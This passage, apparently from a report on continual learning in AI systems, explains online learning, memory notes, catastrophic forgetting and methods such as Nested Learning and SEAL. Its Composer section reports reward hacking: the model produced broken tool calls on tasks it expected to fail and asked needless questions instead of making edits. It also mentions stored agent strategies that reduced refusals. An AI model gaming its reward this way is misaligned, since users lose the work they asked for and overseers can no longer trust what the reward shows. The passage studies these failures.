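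The experiment carried a single set of instructions from one subject to the next, which makes GEPA's loss look more serious than it is. An operator could save the finance instructions and load them whenever a finance question arrives. Storing instructions for each subject takes far less space than storing separate weights. This works only if the system can tell which instructions a request needs.

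In a second experiment, the researchers collected facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, and facts that had stayed the same. The text methods were best at learning the changes. GEPA reached an F1 score of 0.24 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on changed facts at the last stage, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation did worse on stable facts, falling from about 0.30 to 0.15, because it left old beliefs in place and damaged others. GRPO, the reward method that compares a group of answers, learned some of the changes without losing the stable facts.

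None of the eight methods looked up the current Wikipedia article when a question came in. Retrieval is the obvious solution for a fact such as the library's closing time, so the experiment can't show that a system must change its weights to keep up with changing facts. The results are more useful to developers for facts that the system can't look up.

The clearest case for changing weights came from a task where each example contained very little information. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days. Before training, it was right about 50% of the time. GEPA added general advice on financial analysis, and its accuracy on later years fell. Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, though by then few years were left for testing. Small patterns spread over many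 reports are hard to write down as advice, but gradient steps can add them up.

A fourth experiment tested agents on chains of up to ten tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Each instruction was part of the same conversation, so the agent could see everything it had done before. On chains of three tasks, ACE's playbook raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, from 32.4% to 46.5% without changing its weights. Qwen3-8B failed every chain longer than one task until the researchers trained it on successful examples from a stronger agent.

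The trained Qwen3-8B completed 60% of single tasks, 40% of three-task chains, 20% of five-task chains and 6.7% of ten-task chains. Harrington and colleagues attribute this decline to the growing history and the increasing distance to the information that later tasks depend on. But a chain succeeds only if every task in it does, so the rate would fall even if the agent did equally well throughout. An agent that completes each task with probability p completes a chain of n tasks with probability pⁿ. The reported rates imply a p of about 74% for three tasks, 72% for five and 76% for ten. They don't show that the agent got worse as the conversation went on, although the tasks may have differed in difficulty.

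Most of the comparisons used one small model, without the extended reasoning that newer models use. Larger models may make better use of written advice. Harrington and colleagues present the results as evidence about which kinds of update suit which kinds of change, not as a ranking of the methods.

### Whether this counts as learning

Researchers disagree about whether a system with fixed weights can learn after release. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats any process as learning if it writes information from use back into the system and affects its later behaviour. The process may change stored text or, in some experimental designs, the weights themselves. An agent that makes a mistake on Monday, writes a note and avoids the mistake on Tuesday has improved through experience, which is what people ordinarily mean by learning. Anthropic uses the word this way when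 it advertises agents that learn from every session.

Others reserve the term for changes to the model. Goemans and colleagues write that continual learning typically requires the parameters to change over time. On this view, the agent has only received better instructions. The note works because the model could already follow such advice, and the old mistake can return if someone deletes the note. The same objection would apply to a person who relies on a diary, except that a person who loses the diary usually remembers some of what they wrote, while a frozen model retains nothing.

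*MMLA* (2026), a paper on a design that combines several kinds of adaptation, avoids the dispute by classifying methods by what changes and how long the change stays in use. Some methods train a small adapter for a single problem and then discard it, so a change in weights may not last as long as a note. In the agent's case, the system has learned while the model has stayed the same. This answer is the most useful one for someone deciding whether an old test still applies, because it identifies which part to retest.

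### Comparing context, memory and weights

| | Context of one conversation | Memory and notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a change lasts | Until the conversation ends | Until a person or a background process edits or deletes it | Until the operator installs another version |
| Who it affects | The people and agents in that conversation | One user, or every agent that shares the store | Everyone who uses that version |
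| How to inspect it | Read the text, though operators may hide their instructions from users | Read the entries, though a summary may be incomplete | Test the model, since the numbers are not readable as statements |
| How to undo it | Start a new conversation | Delete the entry and its sources, or restore an earlier copy | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lose everything learned since |

Memory is easier to inspect than weights, but reading a stored note may not reveal how it will affect the model's behaviour. The coding agent's strategies came from ordinary software problems, and a reviewer checking them for dangerous content might well have approved them. The researchers saw the drop in refusals only when they tested the agent with the strategies in place.

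Undoing a change is also harder once an agent has acted on it. Deleting the lesson about refunds would stop it from influencing new cases but would not recover the money. If several agents share a store, other notes may already repeat the lesson in different words. A log like Anthropic's helps trace such notes to the sessions they came from, and a developer can limit the spread by letting most agents read the shared store without writing to it.

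## Systems whose weights are updated during use

Online learning changes a model's weights for as long as the system is in service, whereas an agent's notes change only what a frozen model reads. After each prediction, the outcome arrives, a gradient step adjusts the weights, and the next prediction uses the new weights. Google described such a system for search advertising in 2013, and the makers of one code editor now train language models in a similar loop.

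### What the theory guarantees

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. The theory of online learning does not make that assumption. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) models learning as a game of T rounds. In each round the learner commits to some weights and then receives that round's loss function, which gives the loss for any weights it could have chosen. An opponent may pick the loss functions and may base them on the learner's choices. One of Hazan's examples is a spam filter, which has to handle messages written to get past it.

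Nobody can promise a low total loss against such an opponent, so the theory sets a more modest standard. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the learner uses w₁, w₂ and so on, and u is the single choice of weights that would have done best over all T rounds, then

regret = [loss₁(w₁) + loss₂(w₂) + …] − [loss₁(u) + loss₂(u) + …]

The simplest algorithm is online gradient descent, which the computer scientist Martin Zinkevich introduced. It takes one gradient step after each round and, if the step leaves the permitted range, moves the weights back to the nearest permitted point. Its guarantee has three conditions. The loss must be convex, which means that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. The permitted weights must form a convex set in which no two points are more than a distance D apart. And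 no gradient may be larger than G. With a learning rate of D/(G√t) in round t,

regret ≤ 1.5 × G × D × √T

The reason is easiest to see with one weight w, a gradient g and a constant learning rate η. A step changes the squared distance between w and u to

(w − u)² − 2ηg(w − u) + η²g²

Because the loss is convex, g(w − u) is at least as large as the amount by which the learner's loss exceeded u's in that round. A round in which the learner does worse than u therefore pulls the weight towards u, except for the last term, which allows for overshooting. A distance can't fall below zero, so the learner can't go on doing much worse indefinitely. Adding up all the rounds gives

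regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

A higher learning rate reduces the first term and increases the second. The two terms are equal at η = D/(G√T), where the limit is GD√T. With Hazan's shrinking steps, the limit is 1.5 times as large, but the operator doesn't need to know T in advance.

If the weight is an estimate between 0 and 1, the target is always 0 or 1, and the loss is the squared error, then D = 1 and G = 2, so the regret is at most 3√T. The learner's average loss is therefore at most 0.3 higher than that of the best fixed estimate after 100 rounds, 0.03 higher after 10,000 and 0.003 higher after a million. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) states that, in the long run, the average loss is as good as that of any fixed choice.

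Hazan also proves that no algorithm can improve on the square root of T in the worst case. Suppose a learner picks a number w between −1 and 1 each round, and a fair coin then decides whether the loss is w or −w. Every learner has an expected total loss of zero. But after 10,000 tosses one side of the coin leads by about 80 on average, so the best fixed w in hindsight has an expected total loss of about −80.

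The guarantee does not limit how far the weights can move from the ones that somebody evaluated. In the earlier example of an estimate between 0 and 1, suppose the target is 0 for 5,000 rounds and 1 for the next 5,000. The best fixed estimate is 0.5, with a total loss of 2,500. Online gradient descent, starting at 0 and using Hazan's steps, has a total loss of about 36, nearly all of it just after the change. Its regret is about −2,464, far better than the theorem requires. But the weight has moved from 0 to 1, as far as it can go, so a test of the original model does not describe the system's behavior in round 10,000. Moving was still the right response, because a model frozen at 0 would have had a total loss of 5,000.

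A system can perform very badly for an hour and still have a good average over many rounds. The average covers only the loss that the operator chose to measure, so a system with low regret on predicting clicks could become worse in every respect that clicks don't reflect. The theorem also requires convexity. Google's 2013 model meets this requirement, but neural networks with several layers generally don't, so the theorem doesn't cover the later systems from ByteDance and Cursor.

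### Clicks as labels

McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, describe how Google estimated the probability that a user would click on a search advertisement. An auction combined these estimates with the advertisers' bids to decide which advertisements appeared, in what order and at what price. The system made billions of predictions a day. Its models had up to billions of weights but only one layer, which added up the weights of the features present in a case, such as words in the search, and turned the sum into a probability p. If y is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, the gradient for each feature present is simply

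gradient = p − y

At p = 0.02, a click gives −0.98 and no click gives 0.02. One click therefore raises the weights as much as 49 unclicked showings lower them, and the changes cancel out when 2% of showings lead to a click.

Clicks give Google labels at almost no cost, and they are also close to the company's business goal. McMahan and colleagues pointed out in their conference talk that the search engine earns money only if the user clicks.

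The standard theory uses one learning rate for all weights, but Google gave each weight its own. McMahan and colleagues explain why with the example of estimating the chance of heads for each of ten coins. After many tosses of one coin, its estimate should settle, while the estimate for a rarely tossed coin should still respond quickly. Separate rates reduced the system's ranking error by 11.2%, and the engineers considered 1% a large improvement. (The error is 1 minus AUC, where AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen unclicked one.) As a result of the separate rates, the model's behaviour can be nearly stable for common searches and still change quickly for rare ones.

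Google generally judged its models by progressive validation instead of a held-out test. The system recorded its prediction for each new case before training on it, so every case could be used for both testing and training. The engineers also broke the results down by country, topic and page layout, which can reveal problems like the one with the Welsh messages. Progressive validation measures current accuracy well, but its score covers successive versions of the model and is available only after users have seen the results.

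It also covers only the advertisements that the system chose to show. If the model wrongly estimates a new advertisement's click probability at 0.1%, the advertisement loses its auctions, nobody sees it, and no click can correct the estimate. McMahan and colleagues conclude that the system must sometimes show advertisements about which it has little data. They also tried to correct predictions that were systematically too high or too low, but warn that this feedback loop makes it impossible to guarantee in theory that such corrections work without strong extra assumptions.

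### Recommendations that change every minute

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, further shortened the interval between updates. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a recommendation system that the company uses in a commercial product. They built it because a user's interests can shift within minutes, whereas language and the look of objects hardly change over centuries.

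A typical production model takes up several terabytes. Most of that is embeddings, which are lists of numbers the system stores for each user and item. A neural network combines the embeddings into a prediction. Training begins on stored data and continues after deployment on the stream of users' actions. One copy of the model is trained while a second makes predictions for users. About once a minute, the system sends the second copy the embeddings that have changed since the last update. If 100,000 have changed and each contains 1,024 numbers, the update is about 400 megabytes. The network's weights change more slowly, so the system sends them once a day, when traffic is lowest.

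In the evening, therefore, users get recommendations from embeddings that are a minute old and network weights from the night before. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious loss of quality from this mismatch. Still, nobody can have tested that exact combination before it went into service, because each update creates a new one.

Some labels arrive late because a user may buy an item days after seeing it. Monolith therefore gives every request a unique key, stores a description of what the user saw, and matches it with the purchase record when that comes in. As a result, a gradient step today may use a recommendation made by a much earlier version of the model. Negative examples, in which the user did not buy the item or otherwise respond positively, also far outnumber positive ones, so the system trains on only a sample of them and adjusts its predicted probabilities to correct for the sampling.

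Liu and colleagues tested how much frequent updates help, using seven days of public data on advertising clicks. They trained a model on the first five days and simulated online learning on the last two. The AUC was about 79.43% for models that stopped learning after the fifth day, 79.66% with updates about every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates, and 79.80% with half-hourly updates. Updating every five hours gave roughly two thirds of the gain, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added almost nothing.

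The gain was much larger in a live comparison on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where online training improved the AUC by 14% to 18% over ordinary training on each of seven days. The paper doesn't report how old the comparison model was, so part of that difference may be due to the model being out of date. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping the interval as short as possible. The two experiments don't establish that much, but the case for continuing to train at all is strong.

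Monolith saves a copy of its training weights once a day so it can recover from machine failures. These copies could also help an operator undo a day of updates that made the model worse.

### Cursor Tab: when to make a suggestion

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has applied a similar loop to language models. The figures on its two systems come from the company itself. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next action and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

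A suggestion that the programmer doesn't want is a distraction, and sometimes the code simply doesn't contain enough information to predict what comes next. The model therefore has to learn when to show nothing. Cursor explains its method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

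0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, which is better than silence, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, which is worse. A model that maximises this reward makes suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

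An engineer could get a similar threshold by adding a filter to the suggestion model without changing its weights. According to a 2022 outside analysis cited by Cursor, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model with 11 inputs to score suggestions and hid those below 15%. Cursor chose to change Tab's own weights because Tab already contained a much richer representation of the code.

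This method needs data from the current model, so Cursor has to release new versions often. A programmer who rejects one suggestion does not show whether they would have accepted another, and after a gradient step the model makes somewhat different suggestions from those in the collected data. Cursor therefore has to deploy each new checkpoint before it can compute the next step properly. Deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The post mentions no tests between training and release, although the company may have run some.

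The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79. The model improved almost entirely by making fewer unwanted suggestions, which is what the reward encouraged. Acceptance also reflects only a programmer's immediate judgment, and the programmer may delete the code soon afterward.

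### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor's other system is Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands to carry out programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that developers usually train such models in simulated programming environments. These can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the user is much harder to simulate, so Cursor added training on real interactions.

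Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' work with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and computes new weights. It then checks the new checkpoint for significant declines on sets of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if the results are good. A cycle takes about five hours, so people may use several versions in a day. The rewards are noisy, and the company needs large batches of data to make progress.

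In a comparison between groups of users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better signal than whether a user accepted it, because users have more time to find faults. The gains are modest, and Cursor does not report the number of users or a margin of error.

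Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work, a problem called reward hacking. One involved tool calls, which the model writes to read files and run commands. These calls must be in the correct form, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid ones, so those examples received no penalty. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, failure gives −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A genuine attempt then averages −0.6, compared with 0 for a discarded one. Training therefore makes genuine attempts less likely and other outputs, including broken calls, more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

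The second problem arose because part of the reward depended on edits. A risky edit could earn a penalty but a clarifying question could not, so Composer asked more questions and edited less. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which is useful because silence is often the right choice there. Somebody who asks Composer to change a program usually wants the change. Questions are sometimes useful too, so banning them would have been a poor remedy. Cursor noticed the decline in edits through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised, but did not publish the new formula. One possible fix is a small penalty for questions. If a kept edit earned 1, a reverted edit −1 and a question −0.3, editing would be the better choice when its chance of success was above 35%, compared with 50% if questions carried no penalty.

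Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes reward hacking a greater risk but also easier to detect. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users object when their work doesn't get done. This argument is persuasive for failures that users notice. But users may mistake a needless question for diligence, and they initially liked the flattery in the GPT-4o update. Cursor's claim that a higher reward means a better model holds only if the reward reflects what users want, and both hacks exploited cases where it didn't.

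Cursor plans to adapt the loop to longer tasks, where feedback will be less frequent but will concern a finished result. It is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Tests of the general version would not apply exactly to any of these versions.

### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched on Twitter in March 2016, is a popular example of a system that learned bad behaviour from its users. It produced racist and conspiratorial tweets, and Snopes (2016) reported that it went offline less than a day after launch. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

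Microsoft encouraged the popular reading. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to individuals. When the offensive tweets appeared, the company explained that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in a second Fortune article, 2016). But "learning" could mean at least two things here. Tay might have updated its weights from users' tweets, or stored their phrases and reused them, which resembles the memory features of today's chatbots.

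Some of Tay's behaviour needed no learning. The second Fortune article suggests that at least part of the problem came from Tay's design, which made it repeat users' statements to keep them talking. *Repeat After Me*, a critical blog post from flyingpenguin, credits Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student, with tracing the replies to rules from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot library, including a "repeat after me" command that Microsoft should have removed. This is an outsider's reconstruction, and Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed it.

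Microsoft's Tay showed that users can push a public chatbot into bad behaviour within hours, but it is weak evidence about online learning. Snopes concluded that Tay had proved "beyond the shadow of a doubt" that it could learn, but a rule that repeated users' words would also have produced offensive tweets when users dictated them. Better evidence would be a phrase that Tay first produced after the abuse began and used, unprompted, with people who had never typed it. Even then, the phrase could have come from a shared store of text rather than from updated weights. In its apology, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which is consistent with repetition, stored text or updated weights.

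### The claim about Grok 4.20

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.20 in early 2026. Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026), a secondary report, describes a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model's capabilities every week based on real-world use. According to the report, Musk said the model can improve continuously without a full retraining cycle. If the weights did change weekly, Grok would be an important example because it is a general chatbot rather than a narrow tool for programmers.

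The claim can't be confirmed without a statement from xAI specifying what changes each week, and none appears to be public. Doolpa itself notes that the company had published no documentation on how it would number the weekly versions, and that developers were asking whether the same prompt would give consistent results from week to week. New weights would fit the description, but so would new instructions, better search tools or a different division of work among Grok's agents.

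The available documentation suggests that the model is released in ordinary versions, at least to software developers. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026), which tracks changes to xAI's documentation, lists three models with "0309" in their names, apparently a date in March. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20*, a page for customers who use the model through Google, gives a single release date for the reasoning version, 14 April 2026. Neither page rules out more frequent changes to the consumer chatbot.

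xAI earlier described a slower process, in which the company notices faults and retrains the model, as many developers do. After Grok 3 posted antisemitic remarks on X, xAI credited the site's users with helping it identify problems and update the model quickly, CBS News reported around the launch of Grok 4.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Grok 4.5 was SpaceXAI's first release since it acquired Cursor, and that the company had trained the model "alongside Cursor". The phrase might refer to shared data or shared methods, and it doesn't establish that Grok's weights change from hour to hour.

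### Where versioned updating ends

The table orders the cases by how often new weights reach users, as far as the interval is known.

| System | Interval | Source of the signal | Checks before new weights reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith | About a minute for embeddings, a day for the network | Clicks, likes, purchases | The paper describes none for individual updates |
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Cursor's post describes none |
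| Composer | About 5 hours | Users' reactions to the model's work | Automatic tests, including CursorBench |
| Grok 4.20 | A week, according to a secondary report | Real-world use, without further detail | Unknown |
| Google's click predictor | The paper says only that updates are quick | Clicks | The paper describes scoring each case before training on it, but no test for each update |
| Tay | Unknown, if its weights changed at all | Possibly users' tweets | Unknown |

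The time between updates isn't enough to distinguish online learning from versioned updates. Google copied its trained models to many data centres, and Monolith delivers its changes in batches, so even in these systems the copy that serves users can stay fixed briefly between deliveries. Cursor's Composer fits both descriptions. Cursor trains and tests each new checkpoint separately from the one in use, then swaps them, as in versioned updating. But each checkpoint is trained on users' reactions to the previous one, and the cycle repeats about every five hours with no planned end, so it is also online learning.

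For someone who relies on an evaluation, it matters more whether a failed test can stop an update before it reaches users. Cursor can hold back a Composer checkpoint that does badly on CursorBench. In Monolith, a minute of misleading clicks can affect recommendations before anyone has measured the effect. By this criterion, Composer belongs with versioned updates and Monolith with online learning. Tab also belongs with online learning, unless Cursor ran tests that it didn't mention.

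The criterion can catch only the problems that the tests detect. When data collection, training, testing and release together take five hours, there is little time for experienced staff, who gave the best warning about GPT-4o, to spend days talking with the model. Cursor caught the needless questions by monitoring the editing rate, which suggests that checkpoints with this problem had already passed its tests. Checking only for significant declines from the previous checkpoint can also allow many small declines to add up.

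## Why continual learning is hard, and the designs meant to allow it

Monolith and Cursor Tab each keep learning one narrow task, and every day's data contain new examples of it. A general chatbot has thousands of abilities, most of which hardly appear in a day's conversations. Training on new data can damage abilities that those data don't exercise. Continual learning means learning from successive sets of data without this damage.

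### Forgetting with two weights

Take a model with two inputs and two weights:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. Both weights start at zero, and gradient steps raise them equally because both inputs are 1, so training ends at (1, 1). Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0. Its second input is zero, so training on B changes only the first weight, w₁, and ends at (0, 1). The model solves B but outputs 1 instead of 2 for A. The loss on B doesn't include the error on A, so training on B lowered w₁ regardless of the effect on A.

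*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, defines catastrophic forgetting as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. Researchers first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and the AI news site Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. Training on new data can also weaken a model's safety training.

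The two-weight model forgot task A even though one setting of its weights, (0, 2), solves both tasks. Training on B alone never reaches that setting because it doesn't change w₂. If the developer returns to task A after reaching (0, 1), the model's answer is 1 too low, and training raises both weights by 0.5, to (0.5, 1.5). Training on B again gives (0, 1.5), and the model now answers 1.5 on A. After the next round on both tasks it answers 1.75, then 1.875. The error on A halves each round, so alternating the tasks moves the weights toward (0, 2).

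### Replay, penalties and added weights

Alternating the tasks is a simple form of replay, in which the developer mixes old examples into the new training data. To do this, the developer needs the old data or a good imitation of them. Storage costs money, and privacy rules may forbid a company to keep the originals. Replay also protects only the abilities that the examples cover, and a chatbot's developer can't collect examples of every ability worth keeping.

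Another approach adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* names elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017, as one of the best-known methods of this kind. If a₁ and a₂ are the weights after task A, training on task B minimises

loss on B + (λ/2) × [F₁(w₁ − a₁)² + F₂(w₂ − a₂)²]

F₁ and F₂ measure how important each weight is to task A. Each is the average squared gradient of the log-probability the model gives to answers on that task, which statisticians call Fisher information. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty.

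In the two-weight model, under the usual bell-curve assumption behind squared loss, a weight's importance is the square of its input on task A, so F₁ and F₂ are both 1. With λ = 2, training minimises

w₁² + (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²

The minimum is at (0.5, 1). The model then answers A with 1.5 and B with 0.5, so each answer is off by 0.5. A larger λ would reduce the error on A but increase the error on B. The method misses (0, 2) because it penalises each weight's change separately, although task A depends only on the sum of the weights. A penalty on changes in the sum would lead to (0, 2), but a developer would have to record how every pair of weights interacts, and a model with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

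Elastic weight consolidation works better when tasks rely on different weights. If task A's input had been (0, 1), F₁ would be zero and training on task B could change w₁ without penalty.

The developer can also freeze the old weights and add new ones. In the example, the weights (1, 1) stay frozen, and training on task B produces an addition of (−1, 0) that the system applies only to B. The system then gets both tasks right. The most popular version for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA keeps these frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, which together have 65,536 weights.

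An adapter protects old abilities only while the system can switch it off. If the system applied the addition (−1, 0) to every request, it would answer A with 1 again. Separate adapters also share less of what they learn, and Chen, Sun and colleagues note this weakness across the whole family of methods. A small adapter can't hold a large change either. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which would be a poor way to turn it into a book on a different subject.

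### Networks that stop learning

Apart from forgetting, a network trained on a long series of tasks may become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. According to the 2023 preprint, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

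One reason continual learning is hard is that units can stop learning. Many networks contain units that output wx when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose w = 0.5, the input is 2, the target is 0 and the learning rate is 0.3. The unit outputs 1, the gradient of the squared error is 4, and the update changes w to −0.7. The unit's output and slope are then 0 for every positive input. If the next task has positive inputs and needs an output of 3, the gradient is 0 and w never changes.

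Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small share of the least-used units to new random values. In their experiments, this preserved the ability to learn. A model that learned from its users for years would risk losing this ability, but a company can mostly avoid that by training each new version from an early checkpoint.

### Training on the request itself

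Test-time training changes the weights for a single request. Suppose a user supplies a puzzle with three solved examples and one unsolved. The system can hide the answer to each solved example in turn and train an adapter to predict it from the others, using the hidden answers as labels. It then answers the unsolved example and discards the adapter. Discarding it prevents one request from making the model forget what it needs for another, but also means the system learns nothing lasting.

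*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The model, Llama-3.2-1B, has about a billion weights. It solved none of the puzzles when the examples were only in its context, and succeeded in 10% of cases with test-time training. The researchers used only eight test puzzles, chosen to exclude ones unsolvable in standard set-ups, so the figures are weak evidence about harder problems.

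Titans, a Google design from December 2024, trains a small memory network as it processes text. This network runs beside a larger core whose weights stay frozen. The system turns each piece of text into a key and a value, then adjusts the memory network with a gradient step towards producing the value from the key. The targets come from the text itself, so this is self-supervised learning during use.

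The one-weight model can serve as the smallest memory. Suppose it should return 3 for the key 2. If w = 0.5, it returns 1, the gradient is −8 and the weight changes a lot. If w is already 1.45, it returns 2.9, the gradient is only −0.4 and the weight changes little. Google calls the size of this gradient "surprise". Titans also carries some recent surprise forward, so that the memory retains what follows an unusual event, and it lets old content fade. LeMagIT's *Google cherche la clé qui ouvre la porte de l'entraînement en continu* reports that the team is aiming at inputs of more than 2 million tokens.

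### Fast and slow weights

A standard language model's memory works at only two speeds. Its attention layers take in every new token and lose it when the conversation ends, while its other layers never change after training. Google's Nested Learning adds memory that updates at speeds between these two. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presents it as a way to reduce or even avoid catastrophic forgetting.

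Hope, the model built on this idea, combines Titans-style memory with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Each block adds up the gradients from its interval and applies them together at the end. If one block has an interval of 1,000 tokens and the next has 10,000, the first updates ten times as often. A single remark can alter a fast block considerably, but in a slow block it is one contribution among many, like the single library correction in a batch of 1,000 examples. A pattern that keeps recurring changes the slow blocks too.

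The published versions of Hope have between 340 million and 1.3 billion weights. The largest, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged about 58 on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 57 for Titans and 52 for a standard model, according to The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*. These tests measure the design's general quality, not its ability to learn for months.

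A more relevant experiment taught models two languages absent from their training data, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that relied on its context did much worse after the second language than when it learned either one alone. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the context method on at least one of the languages. A version of Hope with three stages of consolidation (the transfer of content from fast to slow blocks) did almost as well as it had on each language alone. But Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that Hope only postpones forgetting, because all the new knowledge must fit into the same number of weights.

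### Models that write their own training text

Nested Learning changes a model's architecture, whereas SEAL keeps an ordinary model and changes what it trains on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, in which the model reads a new passage and writes a "self-edit". The self-edit may restate the passage, draw out its implications or set training details such as the learning rate. Fine-tuning on it then changes the model's weights permanently.

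Reinforcement learning teaches the model to write useful self-edits. The system trains a copy of the model on each self-edit, tests the copy, and rewards self-edits that improve the result. The model therefore learns from both the text it wrote and a score for how much that text helped. The test questions used for the score have to come from outside the model, so SEAL does not learn entirely by itself.

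In a comparison by Behrouz and colleagues, a model answered questions about Wikipedia passages it could no longer see. It got 31.9% right before any training on the passages, only 33.4% after fine-tuning on a passage directly, and 46.7% with SEAL. On the ARC puzzles, SEAL raised the billion-weight model's success rate to 72.5%.

Training on the bare passage probably did so little because reciting a sentence differs from using the fact in it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tracked invented facts in Qwen3 models through 20 to 100 later rounds of training. After training on plain statements, the models scored 27.4 points higher on reciting the facts than on using them. Training on varied restatements cut the gap to 5.4 points. For example, a model trained on many versions of "the library closes at five" is more likely to infer that somebody who finishes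 work at half past five can't return a book that day.

SEAL takes a lot of compute, because each self-edit needs its own round of fine-tuning before its effect can be measured. It also has no special protection for older knowledge, so repeated self-edits can cause forgetting.

### Moving knowledge during "sleep"

The sleep method by Behrouz and colleagues combines Hope's blocks with training text that the model writes itself. The model alternates between a wake phase, in which it receives input, and a sleep phase, in which it receives little or none. Sleep begins when one of the faster blocks is due for an update that would overwrite some of its content.

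The system first computes the fast block's new weights without applying them. It then makes a second version of the model with those weights in the fast block and a new low-rank expert in the next slower block. (An expert is a part of the network that a router can select for some inputs and not others.) The system trains only the new expert, until the second version (the student) predicts text much as the old version (the teacher) does. Finally, it applies the update to the fast block, clears the temporary experts there and starts using the new expert.

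Training in this stage uses two signals. One is the teacher's probability for each next word, as in the on-policy distillation used for DeepSeek-V4. The other is a reward for continuing a text as the teacher did. Part of this reward depends on whether a separate model classifies the two continuations as having the same meaning. The rest depends on how many insertions, deletions and replacements would turn one into the other. If two continuations of ten tokens differ by three replacements, this part is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, provided three is within the permitted limit.

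The second stage is "dreaming", a version of SEAL in which the model writes practice texts and earns a reward when training on them improves its performance. While the model writes, the router adds a randomly chosen expert to mix in unrelated knowledge. A filter keeps mainly the texts with the largest gradients. This process changes the model's weights, whereas the dreaming features from Anthropic and OpenAI rewrite notes.

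The table gives the percentage of questions about unseen passages that the model answered correctly.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the self-written text, which SEAL already used. After 200 passages, the full method scored 3 points higher than SEAL on 974 questions, so chance could account for part of the difference. On the ARC puzzles, it reached 80% against SEAL's 72.5%, a gap of less than one puzzle out of eight. The language experiment provides better evidence for consolidation itself, which prevented most of the forgetting there.

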